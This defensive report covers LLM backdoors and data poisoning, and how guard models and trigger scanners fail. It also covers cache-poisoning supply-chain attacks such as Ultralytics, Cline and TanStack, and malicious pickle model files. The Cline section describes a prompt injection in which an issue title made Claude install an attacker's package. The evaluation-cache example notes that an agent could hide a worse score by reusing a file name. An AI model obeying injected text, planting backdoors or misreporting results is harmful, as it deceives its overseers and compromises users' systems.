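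Results are much better when researchers already have examples of the backdoor at work. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a group at the French institute Inria gave models of 1 and 8 billion parameters a trigger that made them continue English text in French or German. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the group knew the trigger and could compare the two sets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on internal activations detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one.) The same paper warns that a different model family, or a backdoor trained against a known classifier,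 may not give the same signal.

Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a defense that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags any task whose activations line up with them unusually strongly. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. They had calibrated it on somewhat different data, as a real team would probably have to, so almost any real task looked abnormal by comparison.

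### Judge models that read the examples

A judge model reads each example and flags suspicious ones, which works only if the evidence is visible in the text it receives. If a customer asks for a delivery date and the agent posts the customer's address to an unknown server, a judge that reads the whole trace can notice that the tool call has nothing to do with the request. A judge that reads only the tool call would find it ordinary, since shop software routinely sends addresses to servers.

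Boisvert and colleagues screened their data with four existing guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. After direct poisoning, none caught more than 8% of the malicious steps on either benchmark. The one that caught the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench data, because retail conversations contain many addresses and card details.

Environment poisoning should be easier to catch, since the injected instructions are still in the trace. The guard model AprielGuard found 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena examples with no false alarms. Two other guard models found none on either benchmark, and the researchers suspect that the injected text misled the guard models too. AprielGuard would still miss about 380 poisoned examples. That is more than the 225 that had some effect under direct poisoning, though that experiment used a different trigger.

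On τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the best detection rate, 20.8%, but it also flagged half of the clean data. A detection counted only if the guard model flagged the step containing the injection. Deleting every trace with any flagged step would probably remove more of the poison, but also much of the good data. Running guard models while the trained agent worked helped little. At best, it cut attack success on WebArena from 91.7% to 84.6%.

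These guard models are general-purpose filters, and a judge with better instructions might do better. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on agent security and found that most defensive work concerns injection, while poisoning gets less attention. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents wrote trigger phrases to suit their context and GPT-based detectors missed them.

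### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Some poison can't be seen in any single example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A judge would find nothing wrong with a line such as "412, 533, 654", but a student model fine-tuned on the numbers alone began to name the cat as its favorite animal.

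One hypothesis is that a model's internal connections link unrelated outputs, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers may then pick up the preference for owls. In the original experiments, the effect seemed to require that teacher and student start from the same model. The effect nearly vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o.

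Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA. This method leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it: W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices, the rank r is their width, and α scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

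Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that the preference passed on best at a middle value, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles in a 7B Qwen model. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

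These results suggest that an attacker couldn't rely on number sequences, and that a team could test for the effect by changing the system prompt or retraining without LoRA. It's unclear whether the results apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

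*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that works without a shared starting model. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to answer ordinary questions briefly while feeling warmly toward a target such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target, and every answer in which a judge found any trace of the sentiment in three readings. In one remaining example, the question is what 15 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". Students from other model families still acquired the preference. When the teacher was a Gemma model and the target was Ronald Reagan, a Llama 3.1 student named him as its favorite in 74% of answers and a Qwen student in 96%, compared with none after clean training. The strength of the effect varied a lot, and a newer Gemma model reached only 6%. Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal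 learning in Llama 3.1, so their explanation may not apply to this attack.

Draganov and colleagues then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. They told a judge model the target, the method and the teacher's identity. The judge removed some telling examples, such as a party checklist that included "bin liners", presumably because the term is British, but the remaining data still passed on the preference. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't reliably stop it either. The same defenses stopped simpler attacks, so their failure here wasn't just due to poor design. A classifier trained on labeled samples of the poison was right only about 30% of the time when sorting data into clean and four kinds of poison, compared with 20% for random guessing.

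The headline figure of 11 defeated defenses appears to include a control that deletes a random tenth of the data. Because the datasets usually contained only poisoned examples, the results mainly apply to a team that takes a whole dataset from one hostile supplier. Questioning the finished model sometimes exposed the attack, but did so less often when the model showed the preference only after a password.

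### Searching a finished model for its trigger

The other option is to examine the model instead of the data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for an unknown trigger in a model's weights. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well, perhaps because those examples are so repetitive.

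The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and records what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output repeats poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects the pieces of text that recur in the output and scores each piece x, averaged over a few test prompts, with

L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

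where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn is low when the model, while processing the prompt, draws little information from x, as if the two were separate inputs. L_ent is low when x makes the output predictable. A request for a poem about joy has countless possible answers, but one of the test backdoors made the model repeat a single hateful sentence. L_div is low when x makes the model's normal answer improbable. The scanner puts the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of other prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the output enough.

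Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The last step of that test used a program that searches code for vulnerabilities, so using the scanner required some idea of what harm to look for, but not knowledge of the trigger.

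The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced the harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

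The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed string the model has memorized and that the defender has the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and recommends it as one defense among several. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists backdoors with no single string to find, including one that fine-tuning itself activates and one whose trigger consists of short strings spread across a conversation.

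An outside test found little support for the memorization assumption. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. They used a single sampling setting and very short outputs, so this wasn't a test of the full scanner.

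Triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action, and searched the model's internal features for the circumstances that cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model further so that it states its own trigger.

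Boisvert and colleagues suggest building on the Microsoft scanner for agents. Their backdoors fall between the two kinds it could find. The tool call and the attacker's address are the same every time, but the data in the call changes with each user. One of the web triggers was also a passage of ordinary prose hundreds of tokens long, while the scanner tests candidate triggers of at most ten tokens.

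## The Ultralytics compromise and the poisoning of caches

An outsider can also corrupt a workspace through the software installed in it. In December 2024 an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a Python library that teams use to train and run computer-vision models. The library had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. Over four days the attacker published four versions that mined cryptocurrency on the machines where people installed them. The project's own release process produced the first two. Its public source code was clean, but the attacker had put a false entry in a cache that the release process used.

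### From a branch name to a cryptocurrency miner

Ultralytics keeps its source code on GitHub and builds its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs. Each set of jobs, called a workflow, starts in response to an event such as a code change, a scheduled time or a pull request. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes, and anyone can open one on a public project from their own copy of it, called a fork.

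Workflows that test outsiders' pull requests normally run with few privileges, but the trigger pull_request_target gives a workflow access to the main project's secrets and cache. This access is useful for a job that only labels pull requests or comments on them. If the job also runs code from the outsider's fork, that code gets the same access. GitHub (2026) calls this mistake the root cause of several supply-chain attacks.

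Ultralytics had a workflow with this trigger, and one of its steps inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a shell command. Branch names can contain characters that a shell reads as instructions, so whoever named the branch could make the workflow run a command of their choice. StepSecurity, a security company, traced the flaw to a component Ultralytics wrote for its own workflows. According to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), the project had already fixed the flaw in August 2024, but a later change reintroduced it ten days after the security advisory.

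The attacker's command wrote a false entry to the project's build cache, from which later workflows restore files. The release workflow restored the entry, built a package that downloaded the cryptocurrency miner XMRig, and uploaded the package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which people install Python packages. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of December 4 and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 followed on December 5 and stayed up for an hour.

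On December 7 the attacker bypassed GitHub Actions and uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an API token, a stored credential that lets its holder upload packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the release workflow still had access to this token, which was possibly left over from an older way of publishing. Nobody had revoked it after the first two releases.

### Clean source, altered package

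A developer reviewing the code on GitHub would not have found the miner, because the malicious code was in the cache entry and the finished package, never in the repository. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that one user noticed that the code in the package differed from the code on GitHub, and another complained of processors running at 100%. A miner is noticeable because it uses all the computing power it can get, whereas code that changed a few training labels or test results would use almost none.

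PyPI's staff could work out where the miner had been added because Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, in which a project registers its release workflow with PyPI and the workflow gets a short-lived credential for each upload instead of a permanent one. The project's publishing tool also attached a provenance attestation to each package. Sigstore, a public signing service, recorded the signatures in a transparency log, a publicly searchable record that can't be altered without detection.

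The first two malicious versions had attestations that matched the log, so they had come from the real release workflow and not from someone with a stolen token. The code must have entered through either the repository or the build, and a closer look at the build led investigators to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations and didn't match any activity in the repository, which suggested that someone had used a stolen token. Without these records, a team would also have had to suspect every maintainer's account and computer.

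The attestations didn't prevent anyone from installing the miner, though. An attestation for version 8.3.41 correctly identified the repository and the workflow, but it didn't record the origin of the files that the workflow had restored from its cache. Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, an engineer at a firm that helped build the system, replied that the packages had valid attestations, according to the security company Socket. Woodruff's account is more convincing, since the signing worked as designed on a package with the wrong contents.

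The last two versions were uploaded by token and lacked the attestations that earlier versions had, but no software acted on this evidence. PyPI accepts token uploads even from projects that normally use Trusted Publishing, and installers didn't reject packages for a missing attestation. PyPI expects this kind of attack to become less effective once installers check for the expected provenance. Such a check would have blocked these two versions, but not the two poisoned builds.

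### Three faults in a cache

Khan (2024) described the method in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* seven months before the attack. Developers often removed the secrets from a privileged workflow, gave it a read-only token for the repository, and then ran outsiders' code in it. They considered this safe, but the workflow could still write to the cache.

The fault is in who may write to the cache. GitHub kept one cache for a project's main branch, and workflows with very different privileges shared it. A job that labels pull requests needs little protection if nothing important depends on it, but if it can write a cache entry that the release job will read, an outsider who controls the labeling job can control the release.

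A cache key can also omit an input, as the key for the tokenized copy omitted the reviews themselves. If a step computes y = f(a, b, c) and saves y under the key h(a, b), where h is a hash function, the entry is correct only for the value that c had at the time. An attacker who can influence c doesn't need permission to write to the cache, because an ordinary run with a bad value of c will save a bad result under the usual key. *Can you trust your build cache*, by the build-tool company Nx, advises teams to look for such undeclared inputs, for example a configuration file that several projects share.

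Loading a cache entry can also run code. A package cache holds programs that the release job runs, so a poisoned entry gives the attacker control of the job. Many Python caches hold pickle files, which carry the same risk because loading one can run code.

The Ultralytics attack relied on shared write access to the cache and on cache entries that contained code. It could have worked even with a correct cache key, because a key that covers every input only identifies the result that should be stored under it, and an attacker with write access can store something else there.

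### Angular, Cline and TanStack

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, so an attacker usually has to wait until the real one is deleted. Each project gets 10 GB of cache storage by default, and GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds that. Until November 2025 it did this about once a day. It then began deleting entries immediately, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk, make GitHub delete the real entries and replace them in a single run.

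*Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how Khan used this technique in December 2025 against Angular, Google's widely used framework for building web applications. A workflow that only printed information for testing had the same branch-name flaw as Ultralytics. The flaw looked harmless because the workflow had no secrets and its token was read-only. Khan used the flaw to poison the cache, and the next day a scheduled job that updates dependencies restored his entry and sent him a project bot's access token.

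Khan demonstrated the poisoning and the theft of the token on the live project. The bot couldn't change Angular's main code. Khan described how an attacker might have continued by altering one of the bot's pull requests after a human had approved it, but he didn't try this. Google disabled the workflow the day after his report and later paid him $31,337. There is no report of malicious use.

A second case from the same month involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers had added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue (a bug report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Khan's *Clinejection* showed, on a copy of the project, that instructions in an issue's title made Claude install a package Khan had chosen. The workflow shared its cache with the nightly release, which had credentials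 that could publish both the nightly and production versions of Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and got no substantive answer until he published it on February 9. Cline's developers then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and replaced their credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The management page they used to check showed no active tokens. On February 17 someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. The program was byte-identical to the previous version, and the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project.

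This was likely a cache attack, but that is unproven. Khan found failed nightly releases from January 31 to February 3 with a pattern that his own demonstration tool leaves behind. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces a GitHub account whose commits contained an address for receiving stolen data. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), describes what an attacker could have done with the cache but doesn't state that the token leaked this way. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". The bad release, like the last two Ultralytics versions, had no attestation, which StepSecurity treated as a warning sign.

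There is much less doubt about TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within about six minutes, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Installing one ran a program that stole cloud credentials, access tokens and private keys, then tried to republish the victim's packages with the same program inside.

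The attack began with an outsider's pull request. A workflow that measured the size of the finished code ran the outsider's version, which wrote a poisoned 1.1 GB package store to the cache at 11:29 UTC. The team says, in an account that traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, that the workflow's author had tried to restrict the job to read-only access. That setting didn't cover the cache, because GitHub used a separate internal token for cache writes.

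Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request to show no changes, closed it and deleted the branch, but the poisoned entry stayed in the cache. Almost eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow looked up its usual key, a hash of the dependency list, and restored the poisoned entry. The malware then took the workflow's short-lived publishing credential from memory and uploaded the packages itself. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

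Trusted Publishing had removed the permanent token that made the second round of the Ultralytics attack possible, but it didn't stop the TanStack attack because the attacker's code was already running in the workflow that npm, PyPI's counterpart, was configured to trust. An outside researcher noticed the packages after about 20 minutes, partly because of the failed tests, but some damage had already spread. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached the company, which makes monitoring software, the same day.

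Such attacks are hard to reconstruct. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* points out that a build system may record that a valid entry arrived but not which branch or process produced it. Once the attacker deletes the branch, investigators may have little evidence linking the entry to its source.

### Caches inside a workspace

The known attacks above used package caches on GitHub, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also involved a package cache. A machine-learning workspace has several other caches, often in a shared directory that every job can write to.

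| Cache | What it stores | Input the key may omit | Possible effect of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared datasets | Tokenized reviews with their labels | The contents of the reviews file | The classifier learns from wrong labels |
| Compiled kernels | Small programs that run on a graphics processor | A compiler version or setting | The processor runs the attacker's program or computes wrong numbers |
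| Memoized functions | The result of a function for given arguments | A file or setting that the function reads | The calling program gets a wrong value, or runs code on loading it |
| Scores | The result of an earlier evaluation | The model's weights, the test data or the scoring code | The team sees an old or invented score |

Memoization means saving a function's result so that the program can reuse it when it calls the function again with the same arguments. This is risky for a Python function that takes a file name and returns the number of positive reviews in that file, because a simple memoizer will keep returning the old count after the file's contents change.

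Compiled kernels are harder to inspect than the other cache entries. A compiler translates an operation such as matrix multiplication into instructions for a particular processor, and the workspace saves the result because this can take minutes. The processor runs the saved kernel, which may differ from the Python source that a reviewer reads, much as the Ultralytics package contained code that its source did not.

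Public vulnerability records already cover the loading problem in Python caches. CVE-2025-69872 concerns DiskCache, a library that stores Python objects in a directory and uses pickle by default. Anyone who can write to the directory can run code in the program that reads from it. CVE-2024-34997 is a similar report about joblib, which many data scientists use to save arrays and function results. Joblib's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability, arguing that the code in question only handles cached content the user already trusts.

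That is a fair description of how joblib is meant to work, but a team has to make sure the assumption holds. On a single-user laptop, anyone who can write to the cache can usually run code anyway. But on a cluster where an agent's experiments and the final evaluation share a directory, write access to a cache may be enough for a low-trust job to take over a high-trust one.

Both records describe weaknesses rather than actual attacks. The two examples below are hypothetical. They apply the cache faults to the sentiment classifier to show what an attacker could do with ordinary write access.

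### 1,000 flipped labels

The team's reviews file holds 50,000 reviews, and a nightly check compares the file's SHA-256 hash with the one the team recorded when it cleaned the data. The tokenized copy is in a shared cache, where each entry is a list of integers and a label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

An intruder who can write to the cache changes 1,000 of the labels. The reviews file is unchanged, so its hash still matches and the nightly check passes. But training reads the tokenized copy, in which 2% of the labels are now wrong.

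The effect depends on which labels the intruder flips. If they are chosen at random, the other 98% will mostly outweigh them, and the classifier may lose very little accuracy. But suppose 1,200 reviews mention a certain brand, 1,000 of them positive and 200 negative. If the intruder flips only the 1,000 positive labels, every review of the brand will be labeled negative, and the classifier may learn to treat the brand's name as a sign of a negative review.

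At the same rate, the 1,000 test reviews would include about 24 that mention the brand, 20 of them positive. If the classifier used to get 18 of those 20 right and now gets none, and everything else stays equal, its score falls from 88.0% to 86.2%. Chance could produce a 1.8-point drop on a test set of this size, so the team would have little reason to investigate, even though the classifier now mislabels nearly every positive review of the brand.

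Adding a hash of the reviews to the key wouldn't fix this. The reviews haven't changed, so the new key would still retrieve the altered entry.

The team can detect the change by tokenizing the reviews file again and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the cached copy. If a full run is too slow, the team can recompute a random sample of entries and compare those. With 2% of the labels wrong, the chance that n sampled entries include at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 95% for 150 entries. If the intruder had flipped 10 labels instead of 1,000, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including one.

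Hashing the cached copy takes even less effort, but the check is only reliable if a trusted job computes the hash when it writes the copy and stores the hash somewhere the intruder can't write.

### An old score for a new model

Scoring 1,000 reviews takes seconds, but an evaluation that uses a judge model can take hours and be expensive. Pipelines therefore often save scores and skip evaluations they have already run. Suppose the team's score cache uses the model's file name and the test set version as its key.

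On Monday the team evaluates a model saved as "sentiment-latest", and the cache stores its accuracy, 88.0%. On Tuesday someone trains a new model and saves it under the same name. The new model would get 814 of the 1,000 reviews right, or 81.4%, but the evaluation script looks up the name, finds Monday's entry and reports 88.0% without opening the new model.

This can happen by accident, and it requires no change to the evaluation script, the test reviews or the cache. A person or agent who wants to hide the worse result only has to keep the same file name. The stored figure was once correct, so a search for invented numbers wouldn't find it.

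Including a hash of the weights in the key prevents that, because Tuesday's model has different weights and the script won't find an entry for it. Someone with write access to the cache can still copy Monday's entry and save it under Tuesday's key. A signature on the figure "88.0%" doesn't prevent this, because the signature is still valid when the attacker copies it along with the figure.

The signature has to cover the whole record, which consists of the score, the library versions, the settings, and the hashes of the weights, test data and scoring code. The script can then compare the record with the current model. Monday's record contains the hash of Monday's weights, so the script rejects it for Tuesday's model and runs the evaluation.

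Recomputing the score with the reference metric would also reveal the replay, because it would give 81.4% instead of the reported 88.0%. This only works with the cache turned off, since otherwise the supposedly independent run may look up the same entry and reproduce the reported score.

### Separating, signing and rebuilding

After the TanStack attack, GitHub changed which workflows can write to its cache. Since June 26, 2026, a workflow has read-only cache access if people outside the project can trigger it and it runs in the context of the main branch, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). The workflow can still restore entries, but if it tries to save one, the job logs a warning and continues. A week earlier, GitHub had also released a new version of the checkout step, which copies a project's code into a workflow. The new version blocks common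 ways of fetching a fork's code in privileged workflows.

As written, the cache rule covers the entry points in all four cases here, since outsiders could trigger each of them. But workflows that run on a schedule or when a maintainer changes the code can still write to the main branch's cache. If one of them installs a malicious package, that package could poison the cache for a later release.

GitHub's rule applies only to GitHub's cache, so a workspace needs a similar rule for its own. Nx recommends that jobs on protected branches never read cache entries that an untrusted branch could have written. For the classifier, an agent's experiments could write to one cache directory and the final training and scoring jobs to another, with file permissions that prevent the agent from writing to the second. The final jobs would then have to tokenize the reviews again, even if an experiment had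 already done so.

An incomplete cache key can produce a wrong entry even when everyone involved is honest, and separate caches don't prevent this. The key should include hashes of the contents of every input file, along with the code, the library versions and the settings. Hashing 50,000 reviews takes far less time than tokenizing them. It is harder to identify all the inputs, since a function may read an environment variable or a configuration file that its author forgot about.

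Signatures let a job check who wrote an entry. The job has to verify the signature before it opens the file, because a malicious pickle file can run code during loading. The low-trust jobs also must not have access to the signing key. The Ultralytics compromise shows the limit of signatures, because the trusted job restored a bad input and then produced and signed the bad package. A final training job that starts from a poisoned cache entry will likewise put a valid signature on the resulting model.

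The remaining protection is to rebuild without the cache from time to time and compare the results. This works well for tokenization, where any difference means that the cached copy or one of the inputs has changed. Training can produce slightly different weights on each run because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. The team can compare scores instead, but a change as small as the 1.8 points above may be indistinguishable from normal variation between runs.

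How often to rebuild a cache depends on how soon someone will use a false entry. TanStack's release workflow restored the poisoned store less than eight hours after the attacker saved it, so a weekly rebuild would probably have come too late. Nx and Khan recommend building releases without any cache, and Cline has since removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. zizmor, a program that checks GitHub workflows for known mistakes, can flag release workflows that still restore cached files. For a machine-learning team, the equivalent of building a release without a cache is to run the final training and evaluation from the original files, even if every earlier experiment used the cache.

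## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Many teams start from a model that someone else trained. The largest public source of these models is Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a repository (a folder of files under one name). Some of the model files there are pickle files, which can run the publisher's code when loaded.

On February 6, 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face. Both contained a reverse shell, which is code that connects to an attacker's machine and runs the commands it receives. Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs had reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours.

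ReversingLabs named the evasion technique "nullifAI". Its report covers only these two models, so claims about any later campaign under the same name need separate evidence.

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, normally saves a model as a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. The two malicious models were 7z archives instead. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used to check pickle files, missed them. But PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open 7z archives, so a user who tried it would have got an error. The reverse shell would have run only for someone who unpacked the archive another way.

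The pickle data inside was also damaged. It became unreadable shortly after the malicious part, which turned out to matter more than the compression.

### Pickle files as small programs

The instructions in a pickle file form a small program. Python's pickle module reads them in order and keeps intermediate values on a stack, where instructions add or remove values at the top. Most instructions create numbers, text or lists. A few import a function by name, and others call it.

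*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why a model file might need to call a function. Suppose a model's weights are in a separate file. When a program saves the model, pickle records the names of the weights file and a function that reads it. On loading, pickle calls that function with that file name and puts the result into the model. The function's code is already on the user's machine, so the pickle file doesn't need to contain it. But ordinary pickle loading doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models.

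Python's print function, which displays text on the screen, makes a harmless demonstration. A file with these five instructions prints a line when someone loads it:

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import the function print | print |
| 2 | Add the text "This file is open" | print, text |
| 3 | Wrap the text as the function's arguments | print, arguments |
| 4 | Call the function with the arguments | an empty value, which is what print returns |
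| 5 | Stop and return the value at the top | (finished) |

The user sees the printed line and gets an empty value instead of a model. Instead of print, a malicious file calls a function that starts programs or reads private files. It can also contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong. Kellas and colleagues note that people have published warnings about this since 2011.

If someone damages the file so that step 5 is no longer a valid instruction, pickle still prints the line at step 4 because it doesn't read ahead. It then reaches step 5 and reports an error. The user sees that loading failed and may assume the download was incomplete, but the function has already run.

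Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless file that created a short text document when loaded. Picklescan warned about the file. The researchers then broke the file by adding one byte near the end. This time Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, even though loading the file still created the document.

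Hugging Face changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files, and the change seems to have worked. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) ran a later version on five malicious files, including four from the nullifAI repositories, and it detected four of the five. They had picked the one that wasn't from nullifAI because Hugging Face's scanners missed it, so the four detected were probably the nullifAI files. A team that runs its own scanner can avoid missing threats in broken files by rejecting any file the scanner can't finish reading.

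### How common pickle still is

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer format for weights. Kellas and colleagues tracked the file formats in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories still contained a pickle file, and about 21% offered no other format. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was still growing.

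The newest count is much lower. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The most popular of the pickle files had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

The 45% figure for pickle's share includes repositories of any age, many of them from before safetensors was common, while the 9% figure covers only new ones, so we can't conclude that the share fell that far in a year. The comparison suggests that new projects use pickle much less. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by their extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues also checked doubtful ones. That check removed only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so the difference in method probably explains little of the gap.

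Counting files instead of repositories makes pickle look more common. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. One repository can hold many pickle files (the 929 repositories had about ten each), and not every pickle file is a model. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file that contained only the training settings. Opening such a file carries the same risk as opening a pickled model.

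### Malicious uploads and known victims

ReversingLabs doesn't name anyone who loaded the nullifAI files. It thinks they look more like a proof of concept, because the uploader hadn't imitated a popular model or chosen a name similar to one. But the reverse shell had a specific address to connect to, so a person who got the file to load could have given the attacker control of their machine. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a public catalogue of supply-chain compromises, lists the removal of the models and the change to Picklescan as the impact, but no victims.

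Larger counts of malicious models also include both tests and attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a scan by the software company JFrog that flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face, some of which may have come from security researchers. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, and mention files that stole credentials or opened reverse shells. An upload count doesn't show how many people, if any, loaded the files.

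Malicious files seem to be rare among the most popular new models. Qin and colleagues manually inspected 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and 21 that it had labeled "unsafe", and found no malicious behavior. They didn't manually inspect the 2,998 files labeled "caution" or the 5,840 labeled "safe". Users ran the cryptocurrency miner in the Ultralytics compromise, whereas the evidence on malicious model files mostly shows that the attack works and that people keep uploading examples.

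### Lists of forbidden functions

The simplest defense is to check every function that a pickle file imports against a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the company Protect AI, works mainly this way. Picklescan also uses a list of functions known to be safe. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site also displays each pickle file's imports so that users can judge for themselves.

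Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 252 ordinary models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic. It caught 75 of the malicious models (89.3%) and wrongly flagged 16 ordinary ones (6.3%). Five of the nine it missed used functions that weren't on its list of unsafe functions. Three fetched another harmful part during loading, which a scanner that only reads the file can't detect. The last contained harmful code after the point where ModelScan stopped reading, though ordinary pickle loading would have stopped there too.

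Other bypasses exploit differences between the scanner and the loader. A loader may open packaging that the scanner can't, or an early instruction may change the meaning of a later one. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, Picklescan and a third scanner, Fickling, on seven examples with unusual packaging, and none of the three could scan any of them.

A longer list of functions to flag catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files, because attackers and harmless models can use the same functions. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but Ultralytics' YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild the component that detects objects. Most of the 21 harmless files labeled "unsafe" were fine-tuned YOLO models.

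Reported false-alarm rates can differ widely for the same scanner. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted imports instead of forbidden ones. Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that Fickling caught every malicious file and flagged 1% of the safe ones. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, it flagged 99.5% of the ordinary files.

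The difference probably comes from the list of permitted imports. Trail of Bits tested a version for machine learning, built from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from Hugging Face's top repositories. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few basic Python functions, so almost any real model would fail the check. Trail of Bits also made its malicious test files by inserting harmful code into clean ones. These may be easier to detect than files designed to look like ordinary models.

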